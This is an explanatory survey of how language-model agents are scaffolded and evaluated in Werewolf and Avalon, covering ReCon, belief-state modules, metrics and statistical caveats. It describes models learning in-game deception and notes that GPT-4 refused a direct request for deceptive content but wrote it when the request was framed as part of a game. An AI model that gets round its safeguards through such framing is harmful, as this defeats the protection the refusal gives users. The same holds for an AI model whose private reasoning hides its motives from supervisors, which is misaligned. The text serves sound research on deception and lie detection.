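# Agent architectures and prompting schemes for language models playing hidden-role games

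## The games, the agent loop and the measures of skill

Hidden-role games are party games in which each player has a secret role on one of two opposing sides, and the players argue, vote and lie about who is who. The evil side is a minority whose members know each other and try to stay hidden. The good side is larger but knows almost nothing at the start, and has to find the minority by talking and voting. Werewolf and Avalon are the most common of these games in work on language models.

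Since 2023, research groups have run hidden-role games in which every player is a large language model. A language model only turns text into more text, so programmers add a scaffold, which is all the prompts and code that give the model the state of the game, keep records for it, sometimes make it think about the other players, and turn its text into a legal move. When the resulting agent lies well or catches a liar, the reason may be the model, the scaffold, a side that is easier to play, or a weak opponent.

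### Werewolf

A common research version of Werewolf has seven players. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and three plain villagers. Play starts at night. The werewolves, who know each other, choose a player to kill. The seer chooses a player and learns whether they are a werewolf. The doctor chooses a player to protect without knowing the werewolves' target, and if both choices are the same, nobody dies. In the morning the moderator, here a program, announces the result. The survivors then speak in turn, and each may claim any role, true or false, and accuse or defend anyone. At the end of the day they vote, with the option to abstain, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. The good side wins once both werewolves are out, and the werewolves win once there are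 as many of them as other players left.

Much of the tension comes from the seer, who gives the village its best evidence by announcing a result but also shows the werewolves whom to kill next. A werewolf can respond by claiming to be the seer too, leaving the villagers with two claimants, at least one of whom is lying.

Papers use different rules, which affect the odds of winning. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, also used seven players, but with two villagers, a guard instead of a doctor, and a witch who has one antidote and one poison for the whole game. Their good side also needs at least one plain villager alive at the end. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), the seven players elect a sheriff, who speaks last and casts 1.5 votes, and the moderator reveals a player's role on death. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and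 colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, a platform on which commercial models play each other, added a fourth villager to make eight players. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) still used the plain seven-player set-up with seer and doctor, with open models such as Qwen3.6-27B and gpt-oss-20b.

The nine-player version has three werewolves, three villagers, a seer, a witch and a hunter. Under certain conditions, a dying hunter may shoot another player.

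### Avalon

In Avalon, players go on quests that the evil side tries to make fail, and nobody dies. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the six-player game, which has four good roles (Merlin, Percival and two loyal servants of Arthur) and two evil ones (Morgana and the Assassin).

Each round, a leader proposes a team, and the players discuss the proposal and vote on it. If a majority approves, the team goes on the quest. If the vote is tied or fails, the leadership passes to the next player. The team members secretly choose to support or sabotage the quest. Good players must support it, and a single sabotage makes it fail. The evil side wins if three of the five quests fail. If three succeed, the Assassin guesses which player is Merlin. Evil wins if the guess is correct, and good wins otherwise.

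Merlin knows who the evil players are from the start and has to use that knowledge to help the good side, but using it too openly risks assassination. Percival knows which two players are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which. The loyal servants start with no information about the other players' roles.

Avalon gives players firmer evidence than Werewolf does. When a team of two fails a quest, at least one of them is evil, whatever anyone says. A successful quest proves much less, because an evil player may support it to win trust.

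### One turn through an agent

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a nine-player system to study agents that receive explicit estimates of the hidden roles. Their paper, *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, describes the full process by which an agent reaches a decision, such as a villager's vote on the second day.

Only the game engine, the program that enforces the rules, holds the true roles. It determines that the game is in a voting phase and that this villager must act. A context builder then collects what this player may see: the public history of speeches, votes and deaths, any private events for its role, the list of living players, and the currently legal actions. It writes these out as JSON, a plain text format for structured data, and the model receives only that text.

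The code therefore keeps each player's private information separate. A less careful design would put the full game state in the prompt and tell the model to ignore other players' roles, but a correct accusation might then just reflect leaked information. When the prompt doesn't list who has which role, a correct vote has to come from the conversation, the role's own private information or luck.

The model replies in free text or something close to JSON. A parser looks for one of eight action types: speak, vote, nominate a night kill, check, save, poison, take the hunter's shot, or skip. A clean-up step rejects or removes inappropriate content, such as remarks about being an AI or private reasoning that would reveal the player's role. A validator then compares the action with the rules, which prevent a villager, for example, from using the seer's check. If parsing or validation fails, a fallback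 policy substitutes a safe legal action where it can and records the failure. The engine applies the result, logs it, and moves to the next player.

In 200 games with deepseek-chat, Gao and colleagues logged 11,724 decisions, about 59 per game. The fallback ran on 28 of them (0.24%). Formatting errors were much more common in 2023, when Wang and colleagues required team votes in square brackets, such as "[approve]". ChatGPT and Claude complied more than 90% of the time, but Llama-2-70b-chat failed so consistently that the researchers could not test their method on it.

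Such failures can favour one side. Gao and colleagues point out that a witch whose output fails may skip the night, so the good side loses the use of a potion, whereas a werewolf's packmates can still name a victim if its nomination fails. Bad formatting can therefore look like bad reasoning, especially when the model plays on the good side.

The harness in *Game Arena* handles the same problems a little differently. Each event in its log lists who may see it. The model gets a limited number of retries and then forfeits the turn. If the log exceeds the model's input limit, the program keeps only the latest 75%, repeating the cut if necessary, so in a long game a player can lose access to an early claim.

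### The plain baseline and the parts a scaffold can add

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. ReAct, short for "reasoning" and "acting", applies this to agents. The model reads what has happened, writes its reasoning, acts, and then reads what happened next. In hidden-role research, the ReAct baseline is a minimal agent that sees the raw game log, writes private reasoning and then acts. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use an agent of this type for all their Werewolf games. They give it a description of the current task and a small piece of scaffold, an instruction to put the team's victory above personal survival.

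Baselines differ between papers. Wang and colleagues compared their method with chain-of-thought prompting. Xu, Yu and colleagues included a ReAct agent in their tournament, but the "pure LLM-based" agent in their experiments with human players already had a module for deducing roles, which made it a stronger baseline than ReAct.

On top of the baseline, designers add some of the following:

- First-order perspective-taking makes the model infer what the other players are, know or intend before it speaks.
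- Second-order perspective-taking makes it infer what the others believe about it, or would believe after hearing a planned statement.
- A belief state is an explicit record of how probable each hidden role is for each player.
- Message retrieval selects earlier statements from the current game when the full history is too long for the prompt.
- An experience pool stores situations and responses from finished games, scored by outcome, for the agent to search during new ones.
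- A selector is a small trained policy, separate from the language model, that chooses among several action candidates the model has proposed.
- Latent strategies are clusters of similar statements, each of which counts as a single move so that a game solver can handle free speech.

Reinforcement fine-tuning changes the base model's weights using rewards earned in play. To learn what one part of an agent contributes, researchers remove it and play again, which is called an ablation. Testing every combination of several models and scaffolds is more informative, but few groups do it.

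### What the experiments count

Win rate by side is the number of games an agent wins as good (or evil) divided by the number it plays on that side. Some papers also give an overall rate, which averages results from two rather different tasks. Xu, Wang and colleagues added average game length, reasoning that a weak side that lasts longer has played better.

Role-identification accuracy is the share of the other players' roles that an agent names correctly when asked. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) calls this the role hit rate. The score depends on when the agent is asked, because evidence accumulates. In *CaM-Wolf* (2026), a system trained on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, agents were asked after the second round of discussion, and the best agent was right 32.6% of the time.

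Vote accuracy is the share of a good player's votes that land on an evil player. It measures lie detection more directly than win rate does, because teammates cannot spoil a correct vote afterwards. But a player who copies a neighbour's correct vote scores the same as one who worked out the answer. He, Zhou and Sap (2026) measured vote accuracy for Werewolf villagers in *SocialGym*, a collection of 22 social games. GPT-5-mini hit a werewolf with 77% of its day votes and GPT-4o with 76%, compared with 43% for random voting. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, scored 16%, far below random, perhaps because the werewolves were steering its votes.

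Another measure is the preference of a model judge, a second language model that reads two replies and picks the better one. Wang and colleagues collected prompts from 20 full Avalon games with ChatGPT, generated four replies per prompt with four versions of the agent (more than 2,300 replies in all), and had GPT-4 choose between pairs on concealment, logic, contribution to the team, persuasiveness, information and creativity. All the replies were for the good side. These preferences show how a statement reads to GPT-4, but not whether other players would have believed it.

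In the games studied by He and colleagues, a judge's scores agreed with the actual outcome in 92.5% of comparisons between players, which is some evidence that judges are reliable. But that judge scored whole episodes, where the winner may well be visible, so the result is only weak evidence about a judge that compares single replies halfway through a game.

Human ratings replace the judge with people, who either grade transcripts or play in the games themselves. *CaM-Wolf* counted the votes each agent received from human players. Xu, Yu and colleagues recruited 160 people and compared win rates, which is a comparison with human play rather than a rating. Some experiments also label individual statements as true or false, which is the only direct way to count lies.

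### Chance levels

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline for random guessing. A villager in the seven-player game chooses among six other players, two of them werewolves, so a random first vote is right 2 times in 6. In the nine-player game it is right 3 times in 8, the 0.375 that Gao and colleagues use as their reference. These figures assume that everyone survived the night. If the werewolves killed someone, there is one fewer good player to choose from, so a random vote is more likely to be right.

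| Rules | Werewolves among the others | Random first vote, nobody dead | Random first vote after one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven players | 2 of 6 | 33% | 40% |
| Eight players | 2 of 7 | 29% | 33% |
| Nine players | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 43% |

Average voting accuracy over all good roles includes some accuracy that doesn't come from reading people, because the seer can check a player's role. In the seven-player game, the seer's first check finds a werewolf with probability 1/3, and the seer can then vote for that player with certainty. Otherwise, two werewolves remain among the five unchecked players. If nobody has died, a seer who ignores the discussion and guesses among the unchecked players when the check finds no werewolf is right with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 2/5) = 60%.

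Role identification has its own baseline, which takes no skill to reach. A villager in the seven-player game who labels everybody "werewolf" or everybody "villager" scores 33%, because the other six players include two werewolves and two villagers. If the question is only whether each player is a werewolf, answering "no" every time scores 67%. An accuracy such as the 32.6% in *CaM-Wolf* is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of players and the roles in the game.

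In six-player Avalon, a loyal servant who chooses at random which other player to trust will choose an evil one 2 times in 5, and an Assassin who guesses at random will find Merlin 1 time in 4.

Win rates also have a low floor. Suppose the seven-player village eliminates a random player each day, the doctor never saves anyone and the seer keeps quiet. After the first night, two werewolves face four good players. If the village votes out a good player, the next kill makes the sides equal and the werewolves win, so the village must vote out a werewolf on the first day, which has probability 2/6. After the second night, one werewolf faces three good players, and the village must vote out that werewolf the same day, which has probability 1/4. The village therefore wins 1 game in 12, or about 8%. The same calculation for nine players, leaving out the witch and the hunter, gives 3/8 × 2/6 × 1/4,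 or about 3%.

### Side, opponents and number of games

An evil side that wins two games in three may be playing no better than average. In the human experiments of Xu, Yu and colleagues, people playing with six other people won 38% of their games as villagers and 66% as werewolves. The gap can be far wider with language models. When Wang and colleagues gave both sides of Avalon the same chain-of-thought agent on GPT-3.5, good won 15% of the games and evil 85%. *CaM-Wolf* also found a large werewolf advantage with every model and prompt it tried, and attributes most of it to the weakness of the agents. The human figures suggest that a fair part of the advantage comes from the rules.

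A model can also be good at only one side, which a single combined rating would hide. In *The Resistance*, the game Avalon is based on, He and colleagues rated GPT-5-mini best of ten models on the good side, with an Elo rating (the system used in chess) of 1296, but in the middle of the ranking as a spy, with 1076.

An agent's results also depend on its opponents. Xu, Yu and colleagues had five copies of one agent play the good side against two copies of another as werewolves, for 100 games, and repeated this for every pairing of five agents. The resulting grid shows how each agent performs on each side against each rival. This is a good design, but it only ranks those five agents against each other. An opponent's behaviour can also change even when its software stays the same. Xu, Wang and colleagues gave past experience only to the good side so that the werewolves would be a constant baseline,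 but the werewolves' rate of disguising their role still changed, presumably because they were responding to villagers who played differently.

The random deal of roles also affects results, since an agent may draw the strong side, or good teammates, more often than its rivals. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore use about 31,000 games to estimate a separate contribution for each model in each role, rather than ranking models by raw win rate.

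Few studies have close to that many. For a win rate $p$ over $n$ independent games, the 95% margin is roughly $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a win rate near one half, the margin is 14 percentage points for 50 games, the number Xu, Wang and colleagues played per condition, and 10 points for 100 games. Detecting a true rise from 30% to 40% four times out of five takes about 350 games per condition. Dealing the same roles to both versions of an agent, as Gao and colleagues did in their main comparison, can reduce that number somewhat.

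## Recursive contemplation and other perspective-taking prompts

Recursive Contemplation, or ReCon, is an early scaffold that combines first-order and second-order perspective-taking. Wang and colleagues published it in October 2023 and tested it in six-player Avalon. Before speaking, the model guesses the other players' roles, thinks in private, drafts a statement, imagines how a player in each role would hear the draft, and rewrites it. ReCon uses only prompts, so it needs no training and no record of earlier games.

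### The failures behind the design

Wang and colleagues saw chain-of-thought agents go wrong in Avalon in three ways. First, the agents believed liars. In one example, the Assassin suggested replacing a good team member with an evil one, supposedly to balance the team and expose the evil players. This was terrible advice for the good side, but the model playing a loyal servant accepted it, reasoning that evil players could help the quest succeed.

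The agents also gave away secrets. An agent playing Merlin objected to a proposed team by saying that it was Merlin and knew the team included an evil player. Its prompt had warned against disclosing this information, which lets the Assassin identify Merlin.

The remaining problem affects the people supervising the model more than it affects the other players. In the example, Morgana leaves the Assassin off a team to win the good side's trust. The model's chain of thought doesn't mention this motive, so a person reading it would think the proposal was honest play. Wang and colleagues wanted the private reasoning to include the purpose of a deceptive move.

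### Five steps before a statement

Suppose player $k$ is about to speak. $H$ is the public log of the discussion, $I_k$ is the private information that comes with the player's role, $G_k$ is the player's latest guess at everyone else's role, and $p$ is the prompt for the current task, such as discussing a team. The sign $\sim$ means the language model generates the item on its left from the items after the bar.

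Wang and colleagues print the log of a sample game, which the steps below follow. Player 1 is Morgana, player 2 is Merlin, player 3 is Percival, player 5 is the Assassin, and players 4 and 6 are loyal servants. Morgana opens by proposing a team of herself and Percival, and Merlin speaks next. The log contains only public speech, so Merlin's private thoughts and first draft in those steps are invented.

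**Update the role guess.** This is the first-order step:

$$G'_k \sim \text{FirstOrder}(\cdot \mid H, I_k, G_k), \qquad G_k \leftarrow G'_k$$

The prompt directs the model to consider the results of past quests, the list of roles in the game, any player who has hinted at an evil role, and its own earlier guesses. The model is also told not to rely on those guesses alone. It marks each guess "Certain" or "Unknown", a much coarser scale than the numeric belief states some other agents use. The new guess replaces the old one and carries over to the player's next turn. Merlin already knows that players 1 and 5 are evil, but on the first turn he has little evidence about the other players.

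**Think in private.** The model writes a thought $T_k$ that no other player sees:

$$T_k \sim \text{Think}(\cdot \mid H, I_k, G'_k, p)$$

The prompt tells the model to break its role's main goal into smaller goals and to consider that other players may be deceiving it. The model playing Merlin thinks, "Player 1 is evil. If this team goes, the quest will probably fail, so I have to stop it."

**Draft a statement.** The draft $S_k$ follows from the thought:

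$$S_k \sim \text{Speak}(\cdot \mid T_k, G'_k, H, I_k, p)$$

Merlin's draft reads: "I am Merlin and I know that player 1 is evil. Vote against this team."

**Imagine the audience.** This is the second-order step, and its output $O_k$ is an analysis of how the other roles would react:

$$O_k \sim \text{SecondOrder}(\cdot \mid S_k, I_k, H)$$

The model considers each good and evil role and looks for clues in the draft that would reveal the speaker's role. If Merlin is the speaker, the loyal servants would probably vote the team down, as Merlin wants. Percival would learn which of his two candidates is the real Merlin, unless Morgana made the same claim. The Assassin would also know whom to name at the end of the game.

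**Rewrite both texts.** The model revises the private thought as well as the statement:

$$T'_k, S'_k \sim \text{Refine}(\cdot \mid T_k, S_k, H, O_k, I_k, p)$$

Only the new statement $S'_k$ goes into the public log, where the next speaker reads it. In the sample game, Merlin accused nobody, saying that the players were still learning one another's styles and that he would prefer a team of people who had raised no concerns.

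That statement is safe, but it hid Merlin from Percival, the good player who most needed to recognise him, as well as from the Assassin. Percival spoke next, saying that he was inclined to support Morgana's proposal and hoped player 2 would add more to the discussion. He then voted for the team, though the others rejected it. A good rewriting step has to remove the clue that the Assassin would notice and leave one that Percival can use, and the five equations don't guarantee that.

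In the equations, the role guess $G'_k$ is an input to the draft but not to the second-order step. In that step, the model therefore considers how an Assassin in general would hear the statement, and it has to work out again from the log that player 5 is probably the Assassin and has been asking for more varied teams. $O_k$ also does not carry over to the next turn, so the agent keeps no running record of what the others believe about it.

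The five steps take four prompts, because one prompt produces both the thought and the draft. The chain-of-thought baseline uses one prompt per statement. The extra generation costs money and takes time, and it complicates the comparison, since a model may improve simply because it has more text in which to reason. Each step also depends on the previous step's output, which makes formatting errors like those of Llama-2-70b-chat more serious.

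### Win rates in Avalon

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the mid-2023 versions of ChatGPT and Claude 2. They tested ReCon on the good side against evil agents using chain-of-thought prompting, and on the evil side against good agents using ReCon, so the evil agents faced much stronger opposition. ReCon won more often than the baseline on the good side with both models, and on the evil side with ChatGPT, the only model they tried there.

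In the ChatGPT version of ReCon, GPT-3.5 wrote the first thoughts and drafts, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, rewrote them. The chain-of-thought baseline used GPT-3.5 alone. An appendix also gives the baseline's result with GPT-4, without which the comparison would be seriously flawed.

| Good side | Evil side | Games won by the good side |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, GPT-3.5 | Chain-of-thought, GPT-3.5 | 15.0% |
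| Chain-of-thought, GPT-4 | Chain-of-thought, GPT-3.5 | 40.0% |
| ReCon, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Chain-of-thought, GPT-3.5 | 83.3% |
| ReCon, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | ReCon, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 19.4% as printed, probably 29.4% |

Switching the baseline to GPT-4 raised its win rate by 25 percentage points, and ReCon scored another 43 points higher even though it ran partly on GPT-3.5. The better model therefore explains some of the overall gain but not most of it. The Claude 2 results support this, since the gain there didn't depend on GPT-4.

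The percentages appear to come from small samples. Fifteen wins in 18 games give 83.3%, and 8 wins in 20 give 40.0%, although larger multiples of those numbers would fit too. With samples of 18 and 20, the 95% margin of error on the difference between ReCon and the GPT-4 baseline would be about 28 points, so the 43-point gap would be statistically significant. Most of the smaller differences in the paper would not be, including the effect of asking the agents to sound human. ReCon's win rate fell from 83.3% to 77.8% when it had to speak in a human-like style, and to 70.0% when it also had to think in one. Wang and colleagues treat this as a real decline in performance, and it may be, but samples of about 20 games can't establish that.

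The last row of the table appears to contain a misprint. With ReCon on both sides, the paper reports win rates of 19.4% for the good side and 70.6% for the evil side, which add up to only 90% although the game has no draws. If the good side's figure should be 29.4%, the total is 100%, and the two rates match 5 and 12 wins in 17 games.

On either figure, ReCon seems to have been very useful to the deceivers, although its designers presented it mainly as a defence against deception. Wang and colleagues compare the last row with the first. When both sides move from chain-of-thought to ReCon, the good side wins more often and the evil side less often, so they conclude that the method is relatively better at detecting deception than at producing it. But the third row shows that a good side with ReCon won 83% of its games against chain-of-thought opponents, and it won less than a third once those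 opponents had ReCon too. Some of that drop comes from GPT-4, which the evil side gained along with the new prompts.

Safety training did not stop GPT-4 from writing a deceptive message in Avalon. The model refused when Wang and colleagues asked it outright for deceptive content, but it produced a message with the same deceptive logic when the request was part of a game.

The game prompts made evil players easier to detect than they would be in a game among people, because they instructed evil players on a quest to sabotage it by default, even at the risk of exposing themselves. Agents that follow this default don't support quests to win trust, and they cause more failed quests, which give the good side more evidence. ReCon's role-guessing step lists quest results first among the things to consider, so it may have benefited from opponents who were unusually ready to incriminate themselves.

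### Which steps mattered

Wang and colleagues removed four components in turn: the two perspective-taking steps and two larger blocks, formulation (the private thinking before the draft) and refinement (the second look afterwards). Every removal lowered the win rate on each side.

Good players did worst without first-order or second-order perspective-taking, while evil players did worst without refinement. A plausible reason is that evil players already know who is on which side, so guessing roles helps them less, but they still have to make public statements that suspicious players will believe. However, refinement was also the part that ran on GPT-4. Unless the ablated agents used GPT-4 somewhere else, removing refinement also removed the better model, and the ChatGPT ablation can't separate the two effects.

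The comparison judged by GPT-4 was better controlled in one respect, because each version of the agent answered the same prompts and so none could benefit from luck with roles or teammates. GPT-4 preferred ReCon to chain-of-thought on all six criteria, and removing either kind of perspective-taking from the full agent lowered its score on all of them.

Persuasiveness improved less than Wang and colleagues had expected. They concluded from the game logs that private thinking made the agents more concise, and that the agents dropped rousing lines about uniting to defeat evil. GPT-4's ratings apparently favored those lines, but that doesn't show whether other players would have found them convincing.

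When an agent had the formulation block but not refinement, removing its role-guessing step lowered most scores but not the one for concealment. Removing the second-order step from an agent with refinement but no formulation had the same effect. Wang and colleagues infer that perspective-taking protects secrets only in combination with both blocks. This makes sense at least for role guesses, because an agent that has just written down who it thinks everyone is has more to give away, and without refinement it doesn't check its message before sending it.

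GPT-4's scores as judge should be discounted somewhat because of the text it was given. The concealment scores are the least affected, since they were based only on the final public statement. They cover only Merlin and Percival, because loyal servants have no secret to protect. For the other five criteria, GPT-4 was also given the agents' private thoughts, including ReCon's first and revised versions. ReCon therefore had more text in which to show good logic, and the persuasiveness scores were based partly on text that no other player would have seen. GPT-4 may also have favoured text that it had helped to rewrite.

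An example in the appendix shows how much a judge's idea of good speech can differ from useful play. Percival is considering a team of players 2 and 3, who are the Assassin and Morgana. The chain-of-thought Percival supports the team, praises both players as cooperative, and agrees to include at least one evil player for balance. The ReCon Percival calls player 2 a fair choice but suggests bringing in player 4, with himself or player 5. GPT-4, the judge, preferred the ReCon reply on concealment, logic, contribution and creativity. It preferred the other reply on persuasiveness and information, even though that reply endorsed a team with no good players.

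### What the prompts could not supply

ReCon sets when the model is prompted to think about other players, but the quality of the reasoning still depends on the model. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Percival knows that two players are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which, and one of them proposes a team that includes the other. Merlin knows who is evil and would hardly put Morgana on a quest, so the proposer must be Morgana and the other player Merlin. They write that a good human player would see this at once, but the model missed it. In another case, the model playing Percival correctly named players 1 and 6 as the two candidates, then a little later named players 3 and 6 instead.

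The sample game has similar lapses in the votes. Merlin proposed a team of players 3 and 6, both of them good. Player 3 called it a suitable choice but voted against it, then proposed the same team on the next turn. Player 6, who had voted for the team when Merlin proposed it, now spoke in its favour but voted against it. An observer or another agent would learn very little about the players' loyalties from these votes.

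A better role guess can also rest on weak reasoning. In one example that Wang and colleagues count as a success, players 1 and 2 are both on the first quest, which fails, and player 2 then takes part in a successful one. A loyal servant using ReCon correctly concludes that player 1 is the riskier of the two. But player 2's later success is only mild evidence, and the same reasoning would clear an evil player who let a quest succeed to avoid suspicion.

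Wang and colleagues are also cautious about hidden intent. With ReCon, the Assassin writes privately that it has to blend in with the good players and find Merlin, but speaks publicly like a loyal servant. A supervisor who reads both can see the deception. Wang and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether such private text is genuine, and rely on the observation that it consistently matched the interests of the agent's role. That is reasonable evidence in a game where the prompt assigns the motive, but weaker evidence about a model whose aims the supervisor doesn't already know.

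### Re-tests in Werewolf

A scaffold is best tested by people who didn't design it. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) adapted ReCon to seven-player Werewolf to compare it with their own agent, which uses a trained selector to choose among several candidate actions. They compared the prompting methods by having each play against that agent.

| Agent | Wins as villagers | Wins as werewolves |
|---|---|---|
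| ReAct baseline | 16% | 54% |
| ReCon | 20% | 61% |
| Role deduction only | 22% | 61% |

ReCon outperformed ReAct by 4 percentage points as villagers and 7 as werewolves. If each rate is based on 100 games, as in their tournament, the 95% margins on these differences are about 11 and 14 points. The results are consistent with a modest benefit or none, but hard to reconcile with a gain close to the 68 points over GPT-3.5 chain-of-thought that Wang and colleagues found in Avalon.

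The last row shows the agent by Xu, Yu and colleagues without its trained selector or multiple candidates. It sorts statements into likely truths and likely deceptions, infers each player's role, and then acts. It uses only first-order perspective-taking, in a more structured form than ReCon's, and it did as well as the full ReCon procedure. In this experiment, imagining the audience and rewriting the statement had no measurable benefit beyond a good attempt at working out each player's role.

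Xu, Yu and colleagues also made the agents stay silent during discussions, though they could still vote and act at night. Under this restriction, ReAct won 5% of its games as villagers and ReCon won 4%. Restoring speech raised ReAct's win rate by 11 percentage points and ReCon's by 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that any advantage ReCon has comes through conversation, as one would expect of a method that mostly revises statements.

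This comparison may be somewhat unfair to ReCon, because a competing group adapted it to another game. ReAct needs almost no adaptation because it simply reads the log, whereas adapting ReCon means rewriting several prompts about Avalon roles and clues. Xu, Yu and colleagues say that they made the necessary changes and tried their best to choose representative baselines, but they had little reason to spend weeks improving a rival method. They also say that they didn't optimise every detail of their own prompts, so both methods may have been under-tuned to a similar degree.

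The opponents also differed. In Avalon, ReCon faced GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought prompting and an instruction to sabotage quests, while in Werewolf it faced agents trained over many games to win. This explains why its absolute win rate was low, but not why it was so close to that of ReAct, which faced the same opponents. The base model may be a better explanation. Xu, Yu and colleagues trained their agent with gpt-3.5-turbo, and if ReCon also ran on that model throughout, the Werewolf version lacked the GPT-4 rewriting that the Avalon version had.

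Perhaps second-order perspective-taking is less useful in Werewolf. Merlin has to steer his team for a whole game without becoming recognisable, whereas a seer often does best to announce a result openly and accept the danger. Yet a similar share of the good players have a secret in both games, two of four in Avalon and two of five in this version of Werewolf. Werewolves should also benefit from imagining an audience as much as Morgana does, and their measured gain was 7 points. Wang and colleagues said they hoped to adapt the method to Werewolf.

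The Werewolf result suggests it is unsafe to treat 83.3% as a measure of what perspective-taking prompts add in general, but it doesn't refute the Avalon result, because too much changed between the two tests. The large gain was found in only one game, with 2023 models, in experiments run by the designers. The independent test found a small gain that could be due to chance.

### Leaks without a second-order prompt

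ReCon most directly addresses the failure of giving away one's own role, which also occurred in the later Werewolf agents. Xu, Yu and colleagues report that their werewolves sometimes revealed themselves in discussion. They attribute this to the output format, which makes the model reason as a werewolf and then speak as a villager in the same reply, so it can slip from one voice into the other. They suggest separate calls for the reasoning and the statement. ReCon's drafting prompt has the same weakness because it produces thought and speech together, and only the second look can catch the slip.

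Their own agent reduced these leaks differently. The model proposes three candidate statements, and the trained selector learns to avoid the ones that lose games. With enough experience of games in which a werewolf confesses, the selector can do this without representing what anyone believes about the speaker.

Training the language model itself can have a similar effect. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and grouped its statements into clusters of similar moves. In the first round, one cluster consisted of werewolves unintentionally admitting their role. After further rounds of training, that cluster disappeared and new ones appeared, such as posing as the seer with invented results or defending a fellow werewolf by turning suspicion on someone else. Again, the model improved through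 the consequences of statements in play, without being prompted to imagine how others would hear them.

Models can also reason about their audience without a special prompt. In one example from Xu, Yu and colleagues, a werewolf decides not to vote because the other players are calling for unity and an open accusation could make it a target. In another, a werewolf votes against its partner, whom the seer has accused, to keep the others' trust. These second-order thoughts appear in the ordinary reasoning that the agent writes before acting. The agent's selector may have contributed, since it receives each candidate's reasoning as well as its action and can learn to prefer candidates that take the audience into account.

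## Explicit beliefs about who holds which role

Other scaffolds keep a more detailed belief state than ReCon's "Certain" and "Unknown" labels. The language model either writes this belief state itself or only reads one that ordinary code calculates. Accurate beliefs don't help much if the agent doesn't act on them, and in several experiments the beliefs were better than the decisions that followed.

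### A record that the model writes

Xu, Yu and colleagues' 2023 Werewolf agent, which ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, has a deduction module that turns the game log into two documents before the agent acts. This role-deduction method did as well as ReCon in their comparison.

The agent keeps an information record that sorts everything the player has seen into facts, potential truths and potential deceptions. Facts include the player's own role and secret actions, the moderator's announcements and the votes. Other players' statements count as potential truths if the agent rates the speaker's reliability above 6 on a scale of 1 to 10, and as potential deceptions otherwise.

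The other document is a deduction about each of the other players, with four attributes:

- Role is the player's most likely hidden role.
- Reliability is the score that decides how the module sorts the player's statements.
- Reasoning is a written explanation of the deduction.
- Evidence is a list of numbers that point to items in the information record.

If no deduction cites a statement as evidence, the module deletes it from the record, which also keeps the prompt short.

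Xu, Yu and colleagues ask the model for its confidence in its guess about a player's role, from 5 (a random guess) to 10 (certain), and code converts this into a reliability score. They don't ask for reliability directly because they found that the word confused the model, since it could refer to the player or to the deduction. For a player guessed not to be a werewolf, reliability equals confidence. For a suspected werewolf, it is 11 minus confidence, so a certain werewolf scores 1. The model may also answer "Uncertain", which sets the confidence to 6.

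Under these rules, a statement is a potential truth only if the model guesses, with a confidence of at least 7, that the speaker is not a werewolf. All other statements are potential deceptions, including those of players whose role it has not guessed. This default is cautious but crude, since most players in the game are good. The method is also somewhat circular, because the model's guesses determine how statements are labeled, and it uses those labels to make its next guesses. If it wrongly guesses early on that the real seer is a werewolf, it could label the seer's true check results as potential deceptions and become more confident in its mistake.

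Xu, Yu and colleagues removed the attributes one after another and had each version play against the full agent.

| Attributes kept | Wins as villagers | Wins as werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Role, reliability, reasoning, evidence | 30% | 70% |
| Role, reliability, reasoning | 28% | 67% |
| Role, reliability | 25% | 66% |
| Role only | 23% | 62% |

The steps are small. If each rate is based on 100 games, like most others in the paper, even the villagers' total fall of 7 points is within the 95% margin of about 12. But the rates fall at every step on both sides, which would be an unlikely coincidence, so the attributes probably help a little. The table can't be used to rank the attributes, because each version also lacks the ones removed earlier.

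These agents presumably still used the trained selector, which takes the deduced roles and confidence scores as inputs. Unless Xu, Yu and colleagues retrained it for each version, some of the loss may come from the selector missing some of its inputs.

The module helps werewolves even though they already know which side everyone is on. They still don't know who the seer and the doctor are, and those are the players they most want to kill.

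### Log-odds updates in code

In Gao and colleagues' nine-player Werewolf system, code outside the language model stores a probability for each role that every other player might have. A single suspicion score would lose information, because one event can support opposite conclusions. For example, claiming to be the seer makes a player more likely to be the seer, but also more likely to be a werewolf pretending to be one.

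The code updates the probabilities after structured events such as claims, check results, votes, deaths and hunter shots. For observer $i$, target player $j$ and role $r$, an event $e$ has the effect

$$\Delta_{i,j,r} = w(e) \cdot d(e,r) \cdot c_i(s_e)$$

Here $w(e)$ is the basic weight of that type of event, $d(e,r)$ is its direction (for or against the role), and $c_i(s_e)$ is how credible the observer finds the source of the event, $s_e$. The code then adds the result to the log odds of the current belief $b$:

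$$\ln\frac{b_{\text{new}}}{1-b_{\text{new}}} = \ln\frac{b_{\text{old}}}{1-b_{\text{old}}} + \Delta_{i,j,r}$$

Suppose a villager knows nothing about player 5. Three of the eight other players are werewolves, so the villager's belief that player 5 is one starts at 0.375, or log odds of −0.51. Player 2 then accuses player 5. In this invented example, an accusation has a weight of 1 and a direction of +1, and the villager gives player 2 a credibility of 0.8. Multiplying these factors gives an update of +0.8, which raises the log odds to 0.29 and the belief to about 0.57. If the villager gave player 2 a credibility of only 0.2, the same accusation would raise the belief to 0.42.

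Adding a number to the log odds multiplies the odds by a constant, as Bayes' rule does. An update of +0.8 would be correct if players made such an accusation 2.2 times as often against a werewolf as against a good player. A true Bayesian system would have to measure that ratio or derive it from a model of the game. Gao and colleagues set their factors by hand and call the method Bayesian-inspired, with no guarantee that the probabilities are accurate.

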